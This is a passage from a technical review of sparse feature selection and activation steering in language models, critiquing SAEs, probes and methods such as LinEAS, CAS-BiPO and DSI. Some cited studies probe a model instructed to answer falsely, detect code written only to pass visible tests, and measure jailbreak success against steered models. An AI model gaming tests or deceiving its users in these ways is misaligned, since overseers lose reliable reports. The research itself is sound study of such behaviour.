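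Guo and colleagues give an illustrative example from Gemma-2-9B, which they picked afterwards. The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance method that uses only activations and outputs selected 39 features for this kind of question. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised it to 0.403.

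### A stable cue and a varied behaviour

Sparsity can also favour a cue that merely accompanies the behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looking at features that researchers had linked to reasoning. When a model reasons step by step, words such as "wait" recur, while the reasoning itself takes a different form each time.

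Their mathematical model writes the activations on a piece of reasoning as

a × (cue direction) + b × g

The cue direction is the same in every text. The vector g is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The k directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary contains all of them. The sparse code minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute activations.

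Because the directions are at right angles, the penalty acts on each one separately. It moves every activation towards zero by λ/2 and sets any that are smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The varied part consists of k − 1 activations with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows while the threshold stays where it is. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of what survives is at most

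b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

Here u is the threshold divided by the typical size of a varied activation. If a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and there are 100 varied directions, the threshold is 0.25 and the typical size is 0.1, so u = 2.5. By the bound, at most 1.4% of the varied part's squared length survives, while the cue keeps three quarters of its strength. The exact figure, from a formula in the paper's proof, is about 0.24%. With only 10 varied directions, that figure would be about 24%.

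A TopK SAE has the same problem. If it keeps 16 activations and there are 1,000 varied directions, it can capture at most 28% of the varied part, according to the paper's bound for this case.

The varied part disappears because each of its pieces is too weak to pass the threshold. The same can happen to a mechanism split over several features. Correlation between directions plays no role, because all the directions are at right angles and the irrepresentable condition therefore holds with a value of 0.

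Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of how SAEs train, and its result depends on its assumptions. If the varied part were ten times as strong under the same penalty, about 66% of it would survive. Real variation is also unlikely to spread evenly, and an SAE could represent it well if most of it lay in a few directions. The setup also favors the cue, because each varied direction averages zero over reasoning texts, so a ranking by average activation would skip it even without a penalty. The theorem doesn't cover effects on the output, so a cue selected this way may have no effect or may be part of what drives the model.

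### Testing candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, dataset or ranking method, across six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In each configuration, they compared texts containing worked reasoning with ordinary web text and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked features by the difference between the average highest activations for the two kinds of text, measured in standard deviations, and usually kept the top 100 as candidates.

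They first tested whether a few words could activate a candidate feature without any reasoning. For each candidate, they found the word pieces that activated it most, then inserted a few into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations, and 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations.

Those percentages include small effects, since a rise of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to count. They also reflect whichever of several ways of inserting words worked best for each feature. Inserting a few words raised activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, but for only 1% to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

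The second test covered candidates that had not responded to inserted words, with up to 20 per configuration. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each feature was detecting and then wrote two kinds of text:

- Text without reasoning that should activate the feature. It counted if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples.
- Paraphrases of the reasoning that had activated the feature most. They counted if activation fell below 5% of that same maximum.

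These correspond to the question about killing a Python process and the polite request for help getting into a neighbour's email. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning feature, nor did any in the other eight configurations. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

This is good evidence that the features were labeled too generously, but the standard was strict. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three texts of each kind, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. A feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also fail. If the mechanism is spread over many features, we shouldn't expect any single feature to pass, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

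The two tests also examine what activates a feature, while an engineer needs to know what editing it does. Ma and colleagues did edit features in a small steering experiment. They took the three top-ranked features in one configuration and added each feature's direction at twice its highest activation. The model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call the changes minimal in their abstract, but two of the three features lowered accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. The experiment had no random direction of the same size for comparison, so the drops could reflect either the features' role in reasoning or the general harm that a large edit does.

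### What activations and outputs leave undetermined

Guo and colleagues proved that the effect of an edit cannot, in general, be inferred from activations and outputs, however complete the record of both. Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the model's outputs are 1 and 3. The output could equal the first activation, the first activation plus five times the second, or the first activation minus five times the second. All three rules fit both prompts exactly, but adding 1 to the second activation would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on the rule.

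The proof extends this to any number of prompts. The differences between the observed activations span a set of directions. If the average edit moves even slightly outside that set, response functions that fit the data equally well can give the edit any effect, positive or negative. Correlations, group differences and regression coefficients are the same for all of these functions, so these statistics cannot determine the effect. The analyst sees every activation, so the problem does not come from a hidden variable.

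This problem was severe in their experiments. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts and could vary in at most 10 directions. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. Enough varied prompts could in principle span every direction, and the proof would no longer apply, but correlation would still make the effects hard to separate. They estimated that the rest of the activation pattern explained about 99% of the variation along a typical selected direction.

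Anyone with access to the model can avoid the impossibility result by computing gradients. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as the effect of a given edit predicted from the gradient, averaged over prompts. This is the average of the feature's column in the effect matrix.

### Why a probe predicts the wrong effect

A probe is a simple model fitted to activations. If a linear probe predicts the output from a feature's strength, multiplying the probe's slope by the size of an edit to that feature predicts the edit's effect. The gap between this prediction and the intervention attribution splits exactly into three parts. Guo and colleagues use a small example to show that each part can account for the whole gap on its own.

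| Part of the gap | Example | Probe's prediction | Intervention attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual: the slope across prompts differs from the average local slope | The activation is −1 or 1, the output is its cube, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term: the slope includes effects of activations that vary with the feature | Two activations are always equal, the output is the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
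| Edit–gradient covariance: the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity | The activation is 0 or 2, the output is a quarter of its square, and the edit removes the activation | −0.5 | −1 |

Correlated features cause problems through the omitted-variable term. The edit–gradient covariance is zero for steering, which adds the same amount on every prompt, but it matters for ablation. The last example also shows that the attribution, which describes the start of the edit, can miss the effect of the full edit. Completely removing the activation lowers the output by 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other, an average of 0.5, as the probe predicts.

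In practice, the attribution predicted the effects of edits much better than the probe slopes did. Guo and colleagues tested four models, each with one SAE, on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. They took the features with the largest probe slopes and steered each by a small amount. The typical slope was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect, depending on the model, while the attribution almost exactly matched it. Among ablations that changed the output, probes gave the right sign in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradients.

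The 35% is not comparable to the 50% expected by chance, because a prediction of no change counted as a wrong sign. The probes used only the last position of each prompt, and in three of the models about 30% of the selected features were never active there, so the probes predicted no change for them. In the 331 cases where both methods predicted a non-negligible effect, the probe agreed with the gradient on the sign in 217, or about two thirds. Averaging over positions removed most of the problem of inactive features, but the probes still overstated the effects.

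The choice of method also changes which features an engineer would select. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest measured steering effect. It was in 16 comparisons for attribution, 3 for the importance method from the Turkish example, and 1 for the probe's slope. In every model and task compared, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution also had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. Gradients take little computation, so saving computation is a weak reason to rely on activations alone.

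Even a feature with a large effect may not be the mechanism. The alarming-vocabulary feature, for example, would score well by attribution if increasing its activation raised the refusal score. Guo and colleagues also treat mechanism as a separate question from the one they answer.

### Taking apart a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence on a question closer to safety. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. An existing truth probe, a single direction in the activations, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

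They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by the average size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those with the largest gradients.

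They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Probe-only features, which ranked high for alignment but not for gradient, also flipped about 6% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues also chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, using larger sets of 28. The shared features still flipped more answers than the probe-only ones, 12.2% compared with 8.5%, but the gap was narrower.

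The learned mask shows that selecting features from their activations can work. It comes from a sparse fit that gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and penalizes the sum of the weights. The fit targeted the probe's output and never used the model's answers, but it still found the most effective set of features. This is probably because the probe's direction affects the model's answers, since removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of them. The mask found features that carry much of the signal along that direction because it took into account how strongly each one activates. Ranking by alignment alone gives a high rank to features that point the right way but rarely activate.

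The gradient ranking didn't account for activation either, which probably explains its poor result. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, however sensitive the output is to it. The ablation entries in an effect matrix do account for activation, so the 5.4% doesn't fairly measure how well a search over ablations would do.

Removing 16 shared features did not make the model honest. It changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features made the model more likely to say "True" whatever the facts, and removing them weakened that effect. An engineer who only counted flipped answers would think the edit had worked, even though it made the answers less truthful.

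Tiwari and colleagues also fit a logistic-regression probe for the same task and found that its most important features depended on how strongly they regularized it, even though training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. Under the strongest regularization, only about 4 of the top 30 features were also in the top 30 of the unregularized fit. They left this probe out of the main experiments because they had no principled way to determine which features it relied on.

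Another probe detected code that a model had written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Here the failure came earlier, because the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the real ones. An engineer who starts from a probe should therefore check how much of its signal the SAE preserves before choosing features.

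### Where activation-based selection works

Selecting features from their activations can work surprisingly well for steering a model towards a topic. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether an edit can make a model's answers include a given concept. A language model rates how fluent each answer is, how well it follows the instruction and how well it includes the concept. In the original tests, steering with SAE features did worse than simple baselines.

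In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results by changing how they selected and labelled features. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They counted a feature as predicting a tag, such as "baseball", if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each match by how well these predictions agreed with the actual tags, with a heavy penalty for false positives. They also filtered out features with a low output score, a separate estimate of how well a feature steers, and kept the 50 best matches.

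On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a baseline that trains small additions to the model's weights. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Dropping the output score made little difference, so activations and tags were enough to find features that changed the text. Features chosen this way also steered better than random ones when both kept their original, automatically written labels.

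These results are for the best candidates under favourable conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, whereas the original tests used one strength for all. Topics are also an easy case because the cue and the behaviour are nearly the same. A feature that is active on words about baseball and makes such words more likely meets the benchmark's requirement. But a feature that makes refusal wording more likely may not help the model recognize a harmful request.

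The choice of comparison texts may also have helped. Posts in the same forum have similar format and style whether or not they have a given tag, so a feature that tracks only format or style is unlikely to match the tag. Ma and colleagues studied features chosen by comparing worked reasoning with general web text, which differ in vocabulary, layout and subject. A similarly controlled comparison for refusals would use harmful and harmless requests written in the same style and containing the same alarming words.

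## Learning an edit under a sparsity penalty

An engineer can also optimize which features to change and by how much in one calculation, with a penalty or limit that keeps the edit small. LinEAS uses a version of the lasso penalty, CAS-BiPO uses a penalty that moves the edit toward a target sparsity, and Distributed Sparse Interventions uses a fixed limit on the number of units. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* gets similarly small edits by ranking units and capping their number. All four change behaviour with small edits, but the evidence that the edits act on the mechanism is much weaker.

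### LinEAS and the sparse group lasso

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes LinEAS, a method that replaces each activation z at the chosen layers with ωz + b. An activation stays the same if ω = 1 and b = 0. To reduce toxicity, LinEAS fits ω and b to make the activations on 32 toxic sentences resemble those on 32 non-toxic ones.

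For each unit, the loss sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. If the edited values are 1 and 3 and the target values are 4 and 2, the pairs are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the loss is 1. The total loss adds this up over all units and layers. The penalty is

γ × Σ [ λ₁ × (|ω − 1|₁ + |b|₁) + λ₂ × √d × (|ω − 1|₂ + |b|₂) ]

The sum runs over layers, and d is the number of units in a layer. The first term uses |·|₁, the sum of absolute values, as in the lasso, so it can leave individual units unchanged. The second term uses |·|₂, the ordinary length of a vector, and can leave a whole layer unchanged. Statisticians call this combination the sparse group lasso.

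After each gradient step, the algorithm moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and then shortens the vector of each layer's remaining changes. If a layer has changes of 0.3 and 0.4 left, the vector's length is 0.5. Reducing that length by 0.25 halves both changes, and reducing it by 0.5 removes the layer from the edit. LinEAS fits all layers together, so a change in an early layer can make changes in later layers unnecessary.

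The main toxicity results come from LinEAS without any penalty. In Gemma2-2B, it cut the share of completions that a classifier flagged as toxic from 4.0% to 0.7% on one set of prompts and from 13.4% to 4.0% on a harder set. In a separate test on Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues increased the penalty until the edit changed only about 1% of the candidate activations, and toxicity stayed about as low as when the edit changed all of them.

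Sparsity also helped a little in combining edits for two concepts, such as "night" and "fishing". Both concepts appeared in 1.3% of generated sentences with an earlier method that fits each layer separately, 16% with LinEAS, which fits the layers together, without a penalty, and 19% when LinEAS used the sparse group lasso. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the layers together.

These results show that the sparse edits work, but minimizing the LinEAS loss doesn't reliably identify the mechanism because the loss doesn't include the model's output. Suppose that a unit has no downstream effect, but its values on toxic sentences are all 1 below its values on non-toxic ones. With a sparsity penalty of 0.2|b| on a shift of b, the best shift minimizes (1 − b)² + 0.2|b|, which gives b = 0.9. The edit therefore includes this unit, whereas a lasso on the effect matrix would leave it out.

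The choice of layers also seems to depend more on the penalty than on the concept. Edits for "day", "night", "elephant", "football" and "fishing" were all concentrated in the layers at positions 14 to 16 when the penalty favoured few units within a layer, and at positions 5, 8 and 9 when it favoured few layers with many units each. Elephants and fishing have little in common, so these layers may simply be effective places to edit.

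### CAS-BiPO and its target sparsity

*Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) makes a more explicit claim about mechanism. Its method, CAS-BiPO, learns a direction v and a mask m for one middle layer, and adds α × m × v to the layer's activations, multiplying entry by entry. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each of the layer's 4,096 activations. After training, a threshold turns these values into zeros and ones.

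The training data are questions with two answers, one that shows a behaviour such as power-seeking and one that doesn't. If the edit changes the log-probabilities of these answers by Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β × (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. On a random half of the training steps, the method subtracts the edit and rewards the opposite preference, so that the same direction can strengthen or suppress the behaviour. Unlike the LinEAS loss, this one depends on the output, so editing an inert unit doesn't lower it.

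The penalty is λ times the sum of the mask's values, with

λ = 0.0001 × exp(5 × (target sparsity − current sparsity))

Sparsity here is the share of mask values near zero. λ is about 12 times its base value when the target sparsity is 0.8 and the current sparsity is 0.3. It falls back to the base value as the mask reaches the target.

The masks didn't reach their sparsity targets. For power-seeking, targets of 70%, 80% and 90% gave sparsities of 66%, 68% and 68%, while a fixed penalty gave 67%. The formula reverses the sign of the penalty on the steps that subtract the edit, so half of the steps reward a larger mask. For any given mask, the reward and the penalty cancel on average, which may partly explain the shortfall.

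According to Doan and colleagues' sparsity figures, their masks kept about 29–34% of activations for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and 43–45% for hallucination and jailbreaks. They say that their edits use 10–30% of the activations, but that range corresponds to the targets.

The sparse edits, which used a mask, still worked nearly as well as the dense ones. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. At the highest edit strength, power-seeking scored 2.86–2.87 with a mask and 2.94 without one, and wealth-seeking scored 3.96 with a mask and 3.98 without one. When the edits suppressed wealth-seeking instead, the masked edits worked better, lowering the score to 1.12–1.14, compared with 1.40 without a mask.

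### What the mask shows about mechanism

The causal argument depends on a lemma: if the mask selects exactly the activations that carry the behaviour, the edit acts through those activations and suppresses effects through others. The lemma therefore assumes that the method has found the mechanism. The rest of the argument is that everything later layers receive passes through the edited layer. This is true of the layer as a whole, but it doesn't identify which of the 4,096 activations matter.

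As further support, Doan and colleagues edited layer 15 of Llama-2-7B and measured how much each activation changed at layer 16. They report that the 26.7% of activations covered by the mask accounted for 94.3% of the total change. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever an edit adds to an entry at layer 15 is still there at layer 16 unless that layer cancels it. Even an edit with a random mask would therefore tend to change the entries in that mask the most.

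The figure of 94.3% is also doubtful. The average change was 0.0381 for the 1,092 activations in the mask and 0.0174 for all 4,096, which implies that the mask accounted for (1,092 × 0.0381)/(4,096 × 0.0174), or about 58%, of the total change. The study also reports that a random set of 1,092 activations accounted for 51–53% of the change, but a random set of that size should account for about 27%.

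A better control would fix a random mask of the same size, train a new direction for it, and compare the resulting behaviour. If the random mask worked equally well, we would have no more reason to think the learned mask was the mechanism than to think the random one was.

### The jailbreak figures

In their introduction, Doan and colleagues report a 5–10% success rate for jailbreak attacks on the edited model at the highest strength, but in their main results they report about 2%. The rates differ because different language models judged the answers.

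| Edit at the highest strength | Attacks that succeeded, larger judge | Attacks that succeeded, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 0% |
| Mask with a 70% target | 2.33% | 5.33% |
| Mask with an 80% target | 2.33% | 9.67% |
| Mask with a 90% target | 1.67% | 5.33% |

The dense edit was the better defence according to both judges. At half that strength, the sparse edits were the better defence, with attacks succeeding 49% of the time compared with 82% for the dense edit. According to the abstract, CAS-BiPO keeps 97–100% of the dense edit's effectiveness on all four tasks, but that range applies only to the three tasks scored from 1 to 4.

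All 100 test prompts were malicious, and the judges counted irrelevant answers as successful defences. An edit that made the model refuse everything, or talk about something else, would also score 0%. The table therefore doesn't show whether either edit made the model better at recognizing harmful requests.

### Distributed Sparse Interventions and a fixed budget

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) directly limits the number of units it edits. Its method, DSI, chooses them from the individual outputs of all attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. The three models tested have between 69,632 and 147,456 such units.

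DSI tries to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without instructions or examples. For each unit, it first computes the difference between the average activation on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. The edit adds a multiple sⱼ of this difference to unit j. DSI then looks for multiples that minimize the average of

−log(probability of the correct answer)

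with at most n of them different from zero.

DSI first multiplies each unit's activation difference by a smoothed gradient and selects the n units with the largest predicted benefit. It then repeatedly takes a step that lowers the loss, keeps the n largest multiples and recomputes the gradient. Units can enter or leave the edit at each step, and the search stops after at most 50 steps.

A budget leaves the multiples it keeps at full size. If a step gives multiples of 1.2, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, a budget of two keeps 1.2 and 0.9 and sets the others to zero. A lasso step with a threshold of 0.4 would leave 0.8, 0, 0.5 and 0.1. DSI therefore avoids the shrinkage that Su and colleagues blamed for false discoveries. But it searches only near its starting points, so it can miss the best set. A budget that is too small can also still favour a substitute, such as x₃ in the three-variable example.

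Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks. The table gives average accuracy for 64 units, with and without step-by-step refinement. The version without refinement, called one-shot, uses the initial ranking and the same multiple for all its units.

| Model | Answer not in the prompt, one-shot | Answer not in the prompt, refined | Answer in the prompt, one-shot | Answer in the prompt, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
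| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 66% | 89% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 53% | 87% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72% | 86% | 74% | 96% |

A standard dense method reached only 33–63% on the Llama and Qwen models, even at its best layer for each task. With a budget of 2,560 to 4,096 units, depending on the model, the one-shot version rose to 80–88% and the refined version to 89–99%, so refinement matters most for small edits.

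### Interactions and one-shot selection

The one-shot version does worse partly because its ranking considers each unit separately. Ernst and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that computes x². The activation a₁ equals x, a₂ and a₃ both copy a₁, and the output is a₂ × a₃. If x = 1, adding 1 to a₁ raises the output from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Adding 1 to a₂ alone raises it to 2, a gain of 1. With both edits, a₂ is 3 and a₃ is 2, so the output is 6 and the gain is 5. This is 1 more than the sum of the separate gains because the two edits interact, which measuring each edit alone can't show.

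They found similar behaviour in Llama 3.2 on the translation task. Some of the 16 highest-ranked units lowered the correct answer's score, and the best combination of two units generally required a different multiple for each.

Recomputing the gradient after each step captures some of these interactions, because it measures every unit's effect with the current edit in place. Many of the units in the refined edits were missing from the one-shot ranking, so a one-shot edit can work and still omit units that matter in combination.

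The accuracy gap doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing better units, because the refined version also sets a separate multiple for each one. Fitting separate multiples to the one-shot units would distinguish the two effects.

Refinement can also miss an interaction. If the output is the product of two activations that are both zero, both gradients are zero, so a search that starts there changes neither activation. Changing one activation before the search starts makes the gradient of the other nonzero. DSI repeats its search from randomly perturbed starting points, which may help.

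### Whether repeated runs choose the same neurons

DSI runs the search ten times for each task, partly to explore different sets of neurons. Ernst and colleagues don't report how often the runs agree, so the 64 units could be the only small set that works, or one of many.

Ernst and colleagues do report overlap between edits for different concepts. On AxBench, they fitted edits to Gemma-2-9B, each changing 256 units to make the model include a concept in its answers. Among the 150 most successful text-related edits, 81 units each appeared in more than 80% of the edits. On average, then, at least a quarter of an edit's units also appear in most of the others. They suggest that these shared units help the model express concepts in general.

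The shared units may instead produce GPT-4o-mini's writing style. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers that contain the concept, while Gemma wrote the answers without it, so every edit also learns to imitate that style.

Edits for related concepts shared more units, and grouping the edits by overlap placed 135 of the 150 concepts in 26 mostly coherent clusters. This is evidence that DSI doesn't choose units arbitrarily. But related concepts are likely to share correlated features, so edits built from proxies could show the same pattern.

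### Ranking units without a penalty

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (ICLR 2026) scores activations by counting, without using a penalty or optimizing the edit by gradient descent. Its method, AUSteer, takes up to 1,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one, and counts how often each activation is higher with the correct answer. An activation that is higher for 90% of the questions scores 0.9, as does one that is lower for 90%.

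AUSteer edits at most 100 of the highest-scoring activations. It multiplies each one by 1 + 0.9α if that activation was usually higher with the correct answer, and by 1 − 0.9α if it was usually lower. The number of activations and the strength α are tuned for each task.

On five reasoning and mathematics tasks, AUSteer raised the average accuracy of Gemma2-9B from 78.2% to 84.0%. Editing randomly chosen activations raised it to only 79.1%, so the choice of activations matters. But ranking activations by the size of the activation difference instead reached 83.1%. Editing more activations made results worse. On one commonsense test, Llama-2-7B scored 70.8% without an edit, 82.8% with fewer than 100 edited activations, 77.2% with 200 and 70.8% with 1,000.

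*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* also argues that the score identifies activations with a causal effect on the output. The argument starts from a standard approximation:

change in output ≈ gradient × difference in activation

AUSteer then treats a positive difference as favouring the correct answer, which is true only if the gradient is positive. If the gradient is −2 and the difference is 1, the output changes by −2, and if the gradient is zero, the output doesn't change. Because the score doesn't include the gradient, AUSteer selects features by how they activate and has the same weakness as other methods that do this.

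The edits are also too large for this approximation to be reliable. The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100, so the edit multiplies an activation with a score of 0.9 by between 8.2 and 91 if the activation was usually higher with the correct answer. Multiplying a negative activation can move it in the wrong direction. If an activation is −1 with correct answers and −2 with wrong ones, it is higher with correct answers, but multiplying −1 by 10 lowers it to −10.

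### Many edits with the same effect

Even a perfect optimizer can't identify the mechanism if several edits have the same effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows how this can happen. A small edit v changes the outputs by approximately Jv, where J is a table of gradients with one row per output. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so under this approximation adding v₀ to the edit doesn't change the outputs.

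Suppose a layer has two activations, and raising them by u and w raises the score by u + 2w. The engineer wants the score to rise by 10. Any change on the line u + 2w = 10 achieves this, including (10, 0), (0, 5), (2, 4) and (8, 1). The null space consists of all multiples of (2, −1), because raising the first activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the score unchanged.

A second prompt can separate these edits. If the score on that prompt rises by 2u + w, the four edits raise it by 20, 5, 8 and 17. If an engineer wants a rise of 20 there, only (10, 0) works.

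A real layer usually has far more activations than an engineer has prompts. With 4,096 activations and one score on each of 194 prompts, at least 3,902 independent directions have no first-order effect on any of the scores. There are fewer such directions if the edit must preserve the model's whole output, which has tens of thousands of entries, so there may be no direction that leaves all of them exactly unchanged.

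Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea by steering two models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the average trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Steering vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar scores, even when they pointed in quite different directions.

However, the added directions did change the output. In Qwen2.5-3B, they moved next-word scores 85–105% as much as the original steering did. The trait classifiers did not detect most of this change. The experiment therefore shows that many edits have the same effect on a coarse measure of behaviour, which is weaker than showing that they have the same effect on the output.

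Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a direction to the steering vector changed the output less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. For Qwen, the first effect was about 0.71 times the second. Length alone predicts this ratio, because replacing a vector with an equally long one at right angles to it is a change √2 times as long as adding the second vector to the first, and 1/√2 is about 0.71. The ratios for Llama-3.1-8B were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so the added directions may have had a weaker effect in that model than length predicts.

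They also estimate that the null space covers most of the activation space, because the activations they recorded varied in few directions. But this doesn't measure the null space of J, since Guo and colleagues showed that an edit in a direction that never varies in the data can still have a large effect.

### Different meanings of a small edit

When many edits achieve the same change, which one a penalty selects depends on how the penalty measures an edit's size. The table compares the four edits from the two-activation example, all of which raise the first prompt's score by 10.

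| Edit | Activations changed | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Expected disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| (0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 25 | 400 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | 20 | 260 |
| (8, 1) | 2 | 9 | 65 | 80 |

A budget of one activation allows either of the first two edits. The lasso gives (0, 5), which has the lowest sum of absolute values on the line, but this result depends on the units of each activation. A squared penalty spreads the change over both activations and gives (2, 4). The measure in the last column gives (8, 1). If the mechanism is the first activation alone, the right edit is (10, 0), which none of the four measures selects uniquely.

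The last column follows Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They measure an edit by how much it is expected to disturb the model's other features. For an edit e, the cost is

eᵀΣe

where Σ contains the average products of pairs of activations on ordinary text. In the example, the two activations are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 16, so the cost is u² + 16w². Changing the second activation is expensive because ordinary text uses it heavily. If all directions were equally active and uncorrelated, this measure would be proportional to the sum of squares.

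The steering method COAST keeps the length of the activation vector fixed and requires it to reach a chosen cosine with a steering direction. It searches for the vector that minimizes its objective under these constraints. Its edits generally have a small effect but are not sparse, because COAST can change every activation.

In Qwen2.5-14B, average cost and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks, so edits with a higher cost did more damage. Nguyen and colleagues also report that their method gave up to 20% higher accuracy than adding the steering vector, at the same rate of successful steering. Expected disturbance is therefore a better guide to side effects than the number of changed units.

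The measure is no better as a guide to the mechanism, because COAST takes the steering direction as given. It can also overlook rare features. A feature that detects an unusual but dangerous request contributes little to Σ if such requests rarely occur in ordinary text, so an edit can disturb that feature with little effect on the measure. Nguyen and colleagues let engineers give chosen features more weight, but the engineers must know which features to protect.

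### Evidence that a penalty has found the mechanism

A sparsity penalty finds the right mechanism only if editing that mechanism has the lowest penalty of any edit that works. The most direct test is to make a known sparse edit and check whether the method can recover the edited units from the edit's effects alone. The test should include correlated alternatives with a lower penalty than the true units, because otherwise a method that always picks the lowest-penalty edit would pass.

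For a real behaviour, the engineer can repeat the fit with different starting points, samples of prompts and measures of the edit's size. Disagreement between the resulting edits would show that the fitting data allow several solutions. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the edit has found the right mechanism, because the fit can select a proxy with a low penalty every time. It therefore helps to refit the edit using the same number of other units that are closely correlated with the original ones. If these alternatives work equally well, the success of the original edit is no reason to prefer it.

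The engineer should also test whether the model uses the selected units when it produces the behaviour without an edit. For DSI, the engineer could give the model ten translation examples, remove the contribution of the 64 selected units and check whether it can still translate. If translation gets much worse than it does when other equally active units are removed, that would show that the model relies on the selected units. If translation doesn't get worse, backup paths may have taken over, so the engineer should also try removing the units together with likely backups.

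A proxy that contributes to the behaviour, such as the alarming-vocabulary feature, can also pass the removal test. To rule it out, the engineer needs prompts on which the proxy and the proposed mechanism should produce different results. If the selected edit has the predicted effect on those prompts and edits to the correlated alternatives don't, the engineer has good reason to think the penalty found the mechanism for that range of inputs.

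## Selection methods and experiments that separate correlated features

When the data don't distinguish two features, a sparsity penalty selects between them by criteria unrelated to the mechanism. An engineer can reanalyze the same data with a method designed for correlated variables, or collect new data in which one feature changes without the other.

To see what the statistical methods can do, suppose that y equals x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another feature, x₂, has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. Both features have variance 1, and there are 200 observations. In an edit search, x₁ and x₂ would be columns of the effect matrix, and the noise would be the part of the wanted change that no feature explains.

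The irrepresentable condition holds with a value of 0.99, so the lasso would find x₁ with enough data, but with 200 observations it sometimes doesn't. The first feature to enter is the one with the higher covariance with y. The covariance is higher for x₁ by 0.01 on average, but noise makes that difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, so x₂ enters first about 16% of the time. At a correlation of 0.999, this rises to about 38%.

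### Adaptive lasso, elastic net and exact search

The adaptive lasso fits the data twice. The first fit gives a rough coefficient for each feature, and the second is a lasso in which the penalty on feature j is

k × |bⱼ| / |first estimate of bⱼ|

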